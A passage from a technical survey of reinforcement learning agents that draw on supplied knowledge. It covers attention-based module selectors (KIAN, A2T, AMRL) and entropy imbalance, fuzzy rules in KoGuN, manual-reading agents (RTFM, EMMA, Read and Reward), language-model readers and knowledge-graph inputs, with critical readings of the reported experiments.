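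Using the cosine also limits how far KIAN can favour one module. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another. An inner actor with three supplied modules can have at most 71 per cent of the weight, even if it has learned the task perfectly and the modules now hinder it. This may partly explain why, in LavaCrossing, Wolf and Musolesi found more balanced weights in KIAN than in AMRL, which came to rely almost entirely on its dynamic module.

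In A2T, Rajendran and colleagues train the policy that learns from scratch as if it had chosen every action itself, a useful feature that both later designs lack. Unlike AMRL's dynamic module, this policy therefore gets the full learning signal even when its weight is small, and it gradually copies whatever works in the supplied policies.

### Entropy imbalance

Many training methods pay the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, so that it keeps exploring. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

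$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At each step, the agent tries to maximize $r + \alpha H$ instead of the reward $r$ alone, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

An agent that mixes several policies can collect this bonus just by shifting weight to the policy that spreads its probability most evenly. Chiu and colleagues call the result entropy imbalance. Suppose there are four actions and two policies, one uniform and the other giving the actions probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

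| Weight of the uniform policy | Agent's policy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | (0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13) | 1.10 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the two settings that Chiu and colleagues tried in MiniGrid, moving all the weight to the uniform policy earns a bonus of about 0.012 per step. This is small compared with the reward for reaching the goal, but until the agent first reaches the goal, every weighting earns zero reward and the bonus is the only reason to prefer one over another. The flattest policy at that stage is usually the untrained inner actor, because when a rule applies, it often gives one action a probability of 1. The bonus therefore pushes the agent to ignore its supplied knowledge when that knowledge would help most.

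Chiu and colleagues give a proof that if the agent's entropy is at its maximum and one policy is much flatter than the others, the weight of that policy approaches 1. The proof assumes that all the other policies give their lowest probability to the same action, and the claim is false without this assumption. For example, four rules that are each certain of a different action average out to a uniform policy even when no flat policy is included. Imbalance should therefore be worst when the supplied modules agree.

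AMRL's soft selection mixes policies in the same way and does not correct for the resulting bias. Wolf and Musolesi trained it with a software package's default settings, which Chiu and colleagues say include an $\alpha$ of 0.01. AMRL still learned well in their tests, so the bias does not always prevent an agent from using its modules.

In robot control, an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. Each module proposes a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The entropy of a mixture of such distributions has no simple formula, so Chiu and colleagues study its variance instead. For two modules and a one-dimensional action, the variance is

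$$w_1\sigma_1^2 + w_2\sigma_2^2 + w_1 w_2(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

The first two terms reproduce the earlier problem, because shifting weight to the wider distribution raises the variance. The third term adds a new problem, because it grows with the distance between the two means. For example, with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.5 when the means coincide and 1.5 when they are two units apart. A supplied module's mean is fixed in any given state, but the inner actor can move its own. If the supplied module moves the gripper towards an object, the inner actor is rewarded for moving it somewhere else.

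Variance exaggerates this effect because it keeps growing as the means move apart, while entropy levels off once the distributions no longer overlap. With two modules, separation can add at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy.

Separation is not always harmful. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) finds that mixtures do as well as single bell-shaped policies and sometimes better, and that they are more likely to find the best action when there are several separate good ones. The harm in KIAN's setting comes from moving away from a supplied module that gave useful guidance.

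### KIAN's correction

For tasks with a fixed list of actions, KIAN passes each supplied module's preferences through another softmax before mixing them:

$$\tilde\pi_M = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_M\,\pi_M), \qquad \beta_M = \lVert\Phi(s)\rVert\,\lVert k_M\rVert$$

A small $\beta_M$ flattens the preferences, and a large one sharpens them. The cosine ignores the lengths of the query and key, so KIAN can use them to set $\beta_M$. KIAN leaves the inner actor unchanged. In the four-action example, $\beta_M = 1$ turns 0.97 into 0.47 and each 0.01 into 0.18. The module still clearly favours the first action, but its entropy is now 1.28 nats. Moving all the weight to the uniform policy would add only 0.11 nats, compared with 1.22 before.

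The correction weakens prohibitions, because softmax never returns zero. A lava rule that returned (0.5, 0.5, 0) for left, right and forward would give forward, the forbidden step, a probability of 0.23 at $\beta_M = 1$ and 0.04 at $\beta_M = 5$. A person who reads the rule "do not move forward" could not tell from it how weakly the agent applies it.

Designers can also set this softness by hand. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a rule-based controller picks one of nine actions, and the training method gives that action a probability of 0.9. The method uses a penalty, not a selector, to keep the learned policy close to the softened rules, and relaxes the penalty as training goes on.

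For continuous actions, KIAN uses hard selection. It draws one module with the Gumbel-softmax trick and, if this is a supplied module, takes the module's mean as the action. The correction is in the formula for the probability of the action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \approx w_{\text{in}}\,\pi_{\text{in}}(a_{\text{in}} \mid s) + \sum_{M} w_M\,\pi_M(\mu_M \mid s)$$

Here $a_{\text{in}}$ is an action drawn from the inner actor, and the sum covers the supplied modules. KIAN evaluates each module at that module's own proposal, whereas an exact formula would use how likely each module was to produce the action the agent took. KIAN's approximation removes the distance between the proposals from the formula, so the bonus stops rewarding the inner actor for moving away. Chiu and colleagues justify the approximation only for proposals whose means are no more than about 1.25 standard deviations of the narrower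 distribution apart. When the modules disagree strongly, the formula still removes this reward, but it may be a poor estimate of the true probability.

Neither correction removes the bonus, which can mislead even an agent with a single policy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a small problem in which Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus, settles on the wrong range of actions, while PPO finds the right one.

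### Experiments on grids and robot arms

In 2023, Chiu and colleagues reported tests on eight MiniGrid tasks, using PPO, and three simulated robot-arm tasks, using SAC. The arm had to push an object, slide it, or pick it up and place it. The supplied modules were short if-else programs, none of which could finish any of the tasks alone. MiniGrid agents had eight modules, including "go to the goal" and "open the door". The arm had two, one for moving the open gripper to the object and one for moving the closed gripper to the goal.

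The experiments compared KIAN with plain reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning that also imitates the programs, A2T, and KoGuN, a network that takes the programs' suggestions as extra input. Each method had ten training runs per task. Only KIAN succeeded in every task, and its lead was generally larger on harder tasks. A2T barely succeeded with the robot arm, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to entropy imbalance.

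A test without the correction supports that explanation. In MiniGrid, removing the correction hurt performance more as the tasks became harder. In the pushing and pick-and-place tasks, the uncorrected KIAN did worse than plain reinforcement learning without the programs.

Chiu and colleagues also moved trained agents to new conditions without further training. These are some of the average scores:

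| Training and test conditions | Plain RL | KoGuN | A2T | KIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, 5×5 to 16×16 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| DoorKey, 5×5 to 8×8 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| DoorKey, 5×5 to 16×16 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Push, ten times the goal range | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Slide, five times the goal range | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Pick-and-place, five times the goal range | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
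| Pick-and-place to Push | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

KIAN and KoGuN were practically tied on the 8×8 DoorKey grid. In the sliding task, KIAN did worse than every method except A2T, both with the original goal range and with one ten times as large. The supplied programs may be poorly suited to sliding because they carry the object to the goal in a closed gripper.

The largest gap, in pick-and-place, is probably due as much to training as to transfer. Plain reinforcement learning averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.54, which suggests that only a few runs learned the original task and the rest had nothing to transfer.

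### Adding modules in practice

To test whether KIAN can use modules learned from earlier tasks, Chiu and colleagues trained agents on two tasks in sequence, such as unlocking a door and then DoorKey. After the first task, they added the trained inner actor to the supplied modules and started a new inner actor from scratch. KIAN needed less experience on the second task than plain reinforcement learning, KoGuN or A2T did. In most cases, it also learned faster with the enlarged set of modules than with the original set.

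However, these experiments did not test whether a trained selector can use a new module without retraining. In MiniGrid, only the keys carried over, and the query was trained from scratch. In the robot tasks, the query carried over but kept training. A2T relearned its whole selector in both settings, although most of it could have been kept. Chiu and colleagues credit the faster learning to reusing the keys and query, but the extra trained policy in the enlarged set could have sped up learning by itself.

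It is also unclear how useful the keys are without their query. Rotating all the keys and the query together leaves every match unchanged, so the direction of a single key has no meaning on its own. With a new query, a set of old keys mainly preserves information about which modules the agent used in similar situations.

*SurgIRL* (Ho, Chiu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a better idea of when reuse helps. The team trained a version of KIAN on ten simulated surgical tasks. They reused only the keys between tasks with different observations or actions, and both the keys and the query when only the physics differed. For closely related tasks, they also reused the inner actor. Reuse sped up learning in similar tasks, such as following a still target with a camera and then a moving one. When the physics differed, reusing the query did not always help.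 People also had to decide what to reuse. For example, when the task was picking up gauze, the team did not reuse the earlier inner actors, because gauze moves very differently from a needle or a block.

Ho and colleagues report that KIAN's weights can still become highly biased. They added a second bonus for spreading weight evenly over the modules, and the new version did better than the original KIAN on all ten tasks. Like the entropy bonus, this one does not depend on whether a module is useful, so they reduce it as training goes on. On a real surgical robot, the trained policies succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials on each of five object-handling tasks.

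*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) instead calculates a module's key from what the module does, using the action preferences that its policy returns in the current state. Editing a policy could therefore change its weight immediately, unlike in AMRL. The design still has to learn how to turn preferences into keys, and must relearn this for each new task. Its supplied modules are all neural policies from earlier tasks.

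*Lever* (2026) requires no further training. It compares a description of the new task with descriptions of stored policies, then uses each matching policy's past behaviour to predict how well it would do. If no single policy is good enough, it combines several using their Q-values. A list of if-then rules has no Q-values, so it can't be combined this way.

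## Rules and manuals as input to a neural network

Some designers put a neural network between the knowledge and the action because a selector can raise or lower a module's weight but can't correct a rule that is almost right or work out what a manual passage implies in the current state. They argue that people's knowledge of a task is imprecise, covers only some situations and often comes in ordinary language, so the agent should learn how to interpret it and when to depart from it. The drawback is that someone who reads the knowledge may no longer be able to tell how the agent uses it.

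### Fuzzy rules that training can adjust

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *KoGuN*, give the example of a learner driver. If the car has drifted far to the right, the learner knows to steer left, and to steer more sharply the further the car has drifted. But the learner doesn't know how many degrees to turn the wheel or exactly where "far" begins. An ordinary if-then rule needs a cut-off. A fuzzy rule instead uses a membership function, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a measurement belongs to a category. For a drift of $x$, the category "large" might have the membership function

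$$\mu_{\text{large}}(x) = \min(1, \max(0,\ 0.5x - 1))$$

A drift of 2 is then not large at all, a drift of 3 is large to degree 0.5, and a drift of 4 or more is fully large.

KoGuN, the knowledge guided policy network, starts from a handful of such rules. One of its test tasks is CartPole, in which a pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. If we take the positive direction to be right, the six rules for this task are:

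- If the pole leans left and its tip is moving left, push left.
- If the pole leans right and its tip is moving right, push right.
- If the pole is nearly upright and its tip is moving left, push left.
- If the pole is nearly upright and its tip is moving right, push right.
- If the pole is nearly upright and nearly still, and the cart is left of centre and moving left, push right.
- If the pole is nearly upright and nearly still, and the cart is right of centre and moving right, push left.

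A rule is as strong as its least satisfied condition. Training can also adjust a weight $b$ for each condition and one for the whole rule. The strength of rule $l$, which has $k$ conditions, is

$$h_l = b_l \,\min\big(b_{l1}\,\mu_{l1}(s),\ \dots,\ b_{lk}\,\mu_{lk}(s)\big)$$

All the weights start at 1. When several rules recommend the same action, KoGuN uses the strength of the strongest rule as its preference for that action. These preferences are strengths rather than probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1.

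Suppose the pole leans right to degree 0.8 and is nearly upright to degree 0.2. Its tip is moving right to degree 0.5 and nearly still to degree 0.5, and the cart is right of centre to degree 0.9 and moving right to degree 0.6. The two rules for pushing right have strengths of $\min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5$ and $\min(0.2, 0.5) = 0.2$. The last rule, for pushing left, has a strength of $\min(0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6) = 0.2$. The preferences are therefore 0.5 for right and 0.2 for left.

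A person can still trace this calculation by hand after training has changed the weights, but the rule's wording becomes a less reliable description of it. If training reduces the weight on "leans right" to 0.4, a pole that fully leans right counts as leaning right only to degree 0.4, and the wording doesn't show this.

The last two CartPole rules also show that common sense can be wrong as well as vague. They push the cart back towards the centre, which moves the base of the pole inwards and makes the pole tip outwards. The first four rules then push the cart outwards to catch it. A better controller would briefly push outwards first, so that the pole leans inwards and the cart can follow it. Training can lower the weight of a misguided rule, but it can't replace it with a better one.

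### How KoGuN overrides its rules

KoGuN does that job with a refining network, which takes in the state and the rules' preferences $p$ and returns corrected preferences $p'$. In the version that worked best overall, the refining network consists of a hypernetwork and a small second network. The hypernetwork takes in the state and outputs the parameters of the second network, which turns $p$ into $p'$. The correction can therefore be a different function in every state.

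For tasks with a fixed list of actions, the agent's policy combines both sets of preferences:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{w_1\, p + w_2\, p'}{\tau}\right), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Zhang and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.1, which turns small differences in preference into large differences in probability. The rules' share, $w_1$, starts at 0.7 and falls steadily to 0.1 by the end of training. The following table continues the example for a state in which the refining network prefers left by 0.6 to 0.3.

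| Rules' share | Combined preference, right | Combined preference, left | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Both sets of preferences are the same in every row. The agent stops following its rules only because of the schedule, which is the same for good and bad rules. AMRL's selector, by contrast, has to use reward to learn when the rules stop being useful.

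As long as the preferences stay between 0 and 1, the rules' own term can multiply the odds of one action over another by at most $e^7$ (about 1,100) at the start of training and $e$ (about 2.7) by the end. But the rules may have more influence than this, because the refining network also receives their preferences and may have learned to copy them. The share of 0.1 isn't enough to tell whether it has.

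Zhang and colleagues compared KoGuN with PPO on CartPole, FlappyBird and two versions of LunarLander, one with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. They report the results as learning curves, with five runs per task. KoGuN needed far fewer policy updates than PPO, even though the rules performed poorly on their own. In a harder version of CartPole, the agent received its accumulated reward only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. As the delay grew, PPO could hardly learn an effective policy, but KoGuN still could, because even mediocre rules made it more likely to reach a reward.

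On CartPole, KoGuN also learned faster with adjustable rule weights than with fixed ones, and the rules by themselves improved during training. So part of what the agent learned is in rules that people can read. The rest is in the refining network, which accounts for nine-tenths of the weighted sum by the end of training.

### RTFM: reading about an unfamiliar world

KoGuN still needs a person to write the rules and choose the membership functions. Other researchers gave the agent a text and let the network learn to interpret it. The main systems of this kind date from 2019 to 2023 and are now obsolete, because language models now do much of the reading. But their experiments still show what reading a manual involves and how to check whether an agent is doing it.

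Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, built a grid-world game called Read to Fight Monsters, in which the facts change every episode. The agent receives a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a document that lists the members of each team and the weapons that work against each kind of monster. To win, it has to:

1. find the target team in the goal
2. find the monsters on that team in the document, for example goblin, jaguar and lynx
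3. see which of them is present and what type it is, for example a fire goblin
4. find which kinds of weapon beat fire monsters, for example "fanatical" and "shimmering" ones
5. spot a weapon of that kind on the grid, for example a fanatical sword
6. pick it up
7. fight the right monster.

The grid also contains a monster from another team and a weapon that beats only that monster. The agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

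Zhong and colleagues' network for this game, txt2π, uses attention to read the document. It turns each word into a list of numbers $h_i$ and the goal into a list $c$. Softmax then turns the match between each word and the goal, $c \cdot h_i$, into a weight $a_i$. The weighted sum $\sum_i a_i h_i$ summarizes the document, emphasizing the parts related to the goal. The network makes a second kind of summary in the same way, using the contents of the grid in place of the goal. It then changes each grid feature $x$ to $(1+\gamma)x + \delta$, where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ depend on the text. If $\gamma$ is −1, for example, the text cancels the original feature. An earlier design, FiLM, adjusts grid features in the same way, but txt2π also adjusts the text features according to the grid.

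The researchers did not hold out any words for the test, but no assignment of monsters, teams, weapon types and monster types appeared in both training and evaluation. In the simplest version of the game, with stationary monsters and only one monster per team, txt2π won 83 per cent of games on unseen 6×6 worlds, averaged over five runs. FiLM won 49 per cent, and a convolutional network that also received the text won 25 per cent. When the researchers moved the trained agents to 10×10 worlds, the win rates fell to 66, 32 and 13 per cent.

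FiLM won 49 per cent of its games. Zhong and colleagues found that weakened versions of txt2π, which also won about half their games, often picked up a random weapon and then attacked the right monster. An agent can therefore win about half its games while using only half of the relevant information.

The full game has moving monsters, several monsters per team and sentences based on human-written templates. Agents that started on the full game in a 6×6 world won 23 per cent of their training games. Agents that instead trained on a series of gradually harder versions won 65 per cent. On the 10×10 grid, these agents won 43 per cent of games with held-out facts, whereas human players could win consistently.

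Anyone can read the document in RTFM, and the attention weights give some idea of how the network uses it. Zhong and colleagues found that the weights based on the goal were consistently concentrated on the clause that contained the target team. But these weights are weak evidence about the decision. The numbers that represent each word also carry information about neighbouring words, so a high weight on "goblin" doesn't mean that only that word mattered. Several more layers then combine the summary with the grid, and the weights don't show what those layers do.

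### EMMA: learning which words refer to which objects

RTFM makes it easy to match words in the document to objects on the grid, because the agent receives the contents of each tile as words. A goblin, for example, is labelled "goblin" in both places. Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had also told their agent which description belonged to which object. Their agent represented each object with two lists of numbers, one learned from experience and one computed from its description, so that it could use the text without relying on it completely. In new games, descriptions raised the average reward by up to 14 per cent over earlier models.

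Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this help. In their game, MESSENGER, the agent must collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Any of twelve characters and objects, such as a mage, a dog or a plane, can be the message, the goal or the enemy, and these roles change from game to game. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in the manual, and they might call the same object an "airplane", a "jet" or a "flying machine". The agent sees only arbitrary symbols on the grid and is not told which one is the plane.

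An agent could learn some of the vocabulary by counting which words appear with which symbols. To prevent this, Hanjie and colleagues made some groups of entities, such as the mage, the sword and the orb, always appear together in training. Every word for one of them then occurs equally often with all three symbols. To find out which symbol is the mage, the agent has to touch a symbol, see whether it gets the message and compare the outcome with the manual.

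Their network, EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention), uses the same kind of matching as KIAN, but between objects and sentences instead of states and modules. A pretrained language model called BERT, which stays fixed, encodes the words. From its output, EMMA computes a key $k_z$ and a value $v_z$ for each sentence $z$. Each symbol $e$ has a learned query $q_e$. The network then represents the symbol by a weighted sum of the sentence values:

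$$x_e = \sum_z \gamma_{e,z}\, v_z, \qquad \gamma_{e,z} = \mathrm{softmax}_z\big(q_e \cdot k_z/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists, and the weights for each symbol add up to 1 over the sentences. EMMA places $x_e$ on the grid where the symbol was, so the rest of the network receives something like "an enemy is here" instead of "a mage is here". The network can then learn one way of dealing with enemies and apply it to whichever character is the enemy. The training uses only the game's reward.

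The evaluation games never gave a character or object the role of message or goal if it had held that same role in training, and their sentences were also new. The difficulty increased in three stages. In stage 1, three objects stand still near the agent. In stage 2, they can move. Stage 3 has five objects, including lookalikes that the agent can tell apart only by how they move, such as a mage who chases the agent and another who flees. The table gives the percentage of test games won.

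| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Matching by word counts | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| EMMA, told which sentence describes which object | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| Expert human players | 98 | 98 | 84 |

Txt2π had won 98 per cent of its training games in stage 1 and 94 per cent in stage 2. An agent that moved at random would have won 7.8 and 2.1 per cent of them, so txt2π seems to have done worse than chance on the test games. Apparently it had memorized the role assignments from training instead of learning to read the manual, and it acted on them even when the manual contradicted them.

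In stage 3, EMMA wins 80 per cent of games if it is told which sentence belongs to which object, and 10 per cent if it isn't. Its main difficulty there is connecting phrases such as "rushing away" with movement on the grid.

EMMA's use of the manual is easier to inspect than txt2π's. The weights $\gamma_{e,z}$ control everything the text contributes to an object's representation, so they show which sentence the network has linked to which symbol. Hanjie and colleagues plotted these weights for all twelve objects and found that most of the weight was on the correct description. The value $v_z$ remains opaque, so a person can see that the network linked the right sentence to the mage but not what information it took from that sentence.

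When the researchers deleted a random sentence from the manual in stage 2, EMMA's win rate fell from 85 to 33 per cent. A human reader could often work out the missing role by elimination, since the other two roles were still in the text, but EMMA had not learned to do this. Adding a sentence about an absent object lowered the win rate only to 78 per cent. In a separate experiment, the team trained EMMA with some negated sentences, such as "the mage is not the message". EMMA then won an average of 59 per cent of stage 2 test games, and the results varied widely between runs.

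### Read and Reward: turning a manual into extra reward

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, kept the manual away from the policy network altogether. Their system, Read and Reward, uses language models to turn the official manuals of Atari video games into a few numbers, which it adds to the game's own reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, it works like this:

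1. A language model trained to pick out answers from a text searches the manual for the answers to general questions, such as the objective of the game. It also searches for what happens when the player hits each important object, such as a ghost.
2. A larger language model receives these answers and the question of whether the player should hit a ghost in order to win. The system compares its scores for "yes" and "no".
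3. A yes becomes a reward of 5, and a no becomes a reward of −5.
4. During play, a short program checks whether a ghost is touching the player. If so, the agent receives the extra reward.

Unlike RTFM and MESSENGER, this experiment held out no games. It tested whether the manual helps standard algorithms learn a given game when the score is given only at the end. The table shows final scores averaged over three runs. The R2D1 algorithm learns Q-values and has a memory of earlier frames.

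| Game | PPO | PPO with manual | R2D1 | R2D1 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −8.1 | −23 | −2.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 200 | 284 | 1,999 | 3,001 |
| Breakout | 1.9 | 10.2 | 2.1 | 10 |

A third algorithm, A2C, also improved in Tennis and Ms. Pac-Man. Its result in Breakout is unclear, because the paper gives a score of 14 in one place and an average of −4.5 in another, and a Breakout score can't be negative. With the games' normal rewards, the manual didn't improve final scores, though Wu and colleagues report that it still sped up training. They cite a 112-fold speed-up in Breakout for an algorithm called Agent57, but label that figure as from the delayed-reward version, where Agent57's score without the manual was only 2 and therefore easy to match.

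The agents also had help locating objects. In these three games, the researchers labelled objects in about 15 frames by hand and fitted a simple model that read their positions from the simulator's memory. The system found objects in the screen image by itself only in Skiing. It did better than plain A2C there, but it sometimes missed an object or merged two into one, and then gave the wrong reward.

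Read and Reward's interpretation of the manual is easy to check because it is a list of objects, each marked "yes" or "no". A person could correct a mistake before training starts. But the list is cruder than the text. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are worth points for a short time after the player eats an energy pill. The system extracted advice about this from the official manual, but it still penalizes every contact with a ghost because ghosts are marked "no". In Tennis, if the ball is marked "yes", a long rally earns more extra reward than winning the point. This may be one reason none of the four algorithms averaged better than a draw.

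It is also unclear how much the manual itself contributed, because a language model may already have learned from its training text that ghosts are bad in Pac-Man. Performance was the same when the researchers replaced the official manuals with much shorter descriptions from Wikipedia. This fits that explanation, but it could also be because both texts contained the essential facts.

More recent systems let a language model write the reward as a program. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), the model starts from a user's goal and repeatedly revises the reward function based on the results. The rewards were competitive with a human expert's. As with Read and Reward, a person can read the reward function, but the policy an agent learns from it is still an ordinary neural network.

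### Language models as readers

If the agent is a language model, the manual can go straight into its prompt. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 23 Atari games, using code to describe each frame in words. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and the manual was a summary of at most 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Manuals and records of expert play gave the most consistent improvements, over 100 per cent on average, while prompts to reason step by step had mixed effects. However, the models reached less than a tenth of human performance in more than 90 per cent of the scenarios, so even a doubled score was usually very low. The models were small and open, with seven or eight billion parameters, and current models are much stronger.

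Language models can also write the knowledge they use. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) receives no manual and builds its own list of game rules and a strategic playbook from experience. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model writes down rules and winning strategies for text games. For a new problem, the prompt includes this list and an instruction to explain which items the model used and how. Such an explanation is easier to read than attention weights. But the same network produces both the explanation and the action, and the procedure does not guarantee that the items in the explanation are the ones that influenced the action.

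*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) returns to RTFM with a system called HRLLI, in which a language model only encodes sentences and a separate agent learns to act on them. HRLLI splits the document into sentences. Every ten steps, a learned selector scores each sentence against the current state and picks one. A policy trained with PPO then acts on the state and that sentence until the next choice. In the table, "simple" means simple sentences in a fixed order, "natural" means natural language in shuffled order, and the numbers are percentages of games won.

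| Method | One monster, simple | One monster, natural | Two monsters, simple | Two monsters, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π, 1 million steps | 38 | 42 | 9 | 8 |
| txt2π, 100 million steps | 99 | 50 | 24 | 24 |
| Reader | 99 | 63 | 50 | 24 |
| HRLLI, 1 million steps | 99 | 79 | 60 | 29 |
| Planner with the real simulator | 97 | 97 | 83 | 83 |

Reader learns a world model from the text and plans with it. HRLLI matches or beats it in every column, but both do badly with two monsters and natural language. An agent that guesses both the weapon and the monster would win about a quarter of those games, so a win rate of 29 per cent is little better than guessing. HRLLI may do badly partly because the agent has to combine a sentence about teams with one about weapons to choose the right weapon, but the selector scores each sentence separately and passes on only one at a time.

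A person can see which sentence the agent selects at each stage. Zhang, Koziak and Guo count this as a gain in interpretability over networks that take in the whole document. The gain is limited because a neural network makes the choice and the policy receives the sentence as a list of 256 numbers. One of their tests also raises doubts about how much the choice matters. When the selector sampled a sentence at random according to its scores, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, the win rate only fell from 30 to 29 per cent with two monsters and natural language in a fixed order. Either the selector nearly always gave one sentence almost all the probability, or the policy didn't depend much on which sentence it received.

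### Knowledge graphs as input

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (key, opens, door). It is as easy to read as a short list of rules, and the agent doesn't have to understand sentences to use it. But a policy network takes numbers as input, so a graph neural network usually has to compress the graph first. It gives each item in the graph a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of connected items.

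The 2026 thesis *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* adds such a network to existing policies as an adapter. At each step, the adapter merges a fixed graph of facts about the task with a graph of the current scene. It encodes the result as a fixed-length vector and appends it to the features the policy network computes from its observation. The policy network doesn't have to change. To use the adapter in a new environment, a designer lists a few entities and three to six types of relation. The thesis tests it with four kinds of policy network in four environments, including MiniGrid, a cooking game and simulated homes in which a robot searches for objects. With the adapter, some agents reached the same final reward in about a third of the steps, and others reached a higher reward within a fixed number of steps.

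Part of this gain may come from the graph of the scene rather than the facts about the task. In some of the environments, a program builds that graph from the simulator's internal state, which may include things the agent can't see.

The robot-arm system in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a graph with relations such as "on", "under" and "behind", which anyone can check against the scene. These relations are no longer readable after a graph network compresses the whole graph into 32 numbers, and the reward for the robot's task determines what those numbers represent. Even the original graph is only partly readable, because alongside each object's position and size it includes 512 numbers from an image-recognition model.

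*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) compares different ways of giving an agent the same knowledge. The agents trained with PPO for 120,000 steps on a 5×5 version of DoorKey. Each score is the area under the learning curve, averaged over ten runs, and is high when an agent learns early and keeps succeeding.

| How the agent receives the graph | Score |
|---|---|
| No graph | 0.37 |
| Simple extra inputs, such as "carrying a key" | 0.37 |
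| Graph network with fixed random parameters | 0.48 |
| Graph network trained along with the policy | 0.585 |
| Extra reward for progress | 0.66 |
| Mask on actions that the graph marks as irrelevant | 0.77 |

The simple inputs made no difference, probably because they only repeated information already in the agent's observations. Training a graph network gave better results than using no graph, but with ten runs the difference could be chance ($p \approx 0.14$), and it disappeared on the 6×6 grid. In this study, the graph helped more when it changed the reward or the available actions than when it was an input the network could ignore.

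The extra reward in Syed's study also avoids a weakness of Read and Reward. It uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that is higher when the agent has a key, sees an open door or sees the goal. On each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, these payments cancel except for the first and last terms. With the potential set to zero at the end, the discounted total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the payments can't change which policy is best. An agent that repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again gains nothing, because each drop costs what the next pick-up earns. Read and Reward pays its 5 points at every contact, so an agent can profit from repeating the contact. The guarantee strictly requires a potential that depends on the full state, whereas Syed's depends on the agent's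 partial view, but Syed found no sign that this distorted the final policies.

To find out whether the agents used the facts in the graph, Syed shuffled its connections, which kept the number of triples the same but made most of them false. The trained graph network's score fell from 0.585 to 0.39, close to the score without a graph. This suggests that the network was using the graph's facts, although the drop could also be due to chance. Like deleting sentences for EMMA, this test works even when nobody can interpret the numbers inside the network.

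The thesis reports that its adapter keeps its advantage when half of the graph's nodes are missing. This is reassuring if the graph might be incomplete, but it also means that a person who removes an item from the graph can't count on the agent to behave differently. A network that learns to make up for errors in its knowledge may also make up for a deliberate correction. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) instead want an edit to their readable specification to take effect immediately, and they outline a way to evaluate agents by making such edits.

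## Retrieving past experience to choose an action

Records of past play are easier to act on than rules or manuals, because they show what someone did in a particular situation and how it turned out. Researchers call the use of such records case-based reasoning. *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen et al., 2022) gives the example of a host who goes to the grocery store early because they remember that it sold out of fresh produce before the last holiday meal.

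Many reinforcement learning agents use their stored experience only to adjust the parameters of a network. Goyal and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The network has limited capacity, so it loses details that might matter later, and it may take many updates for a new experience to change the agent's behaviour. An agent with a retrieval module instead consults its stored experience while it acts.

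### Finding and copying the nearest case

A retrieval module works in four steps:

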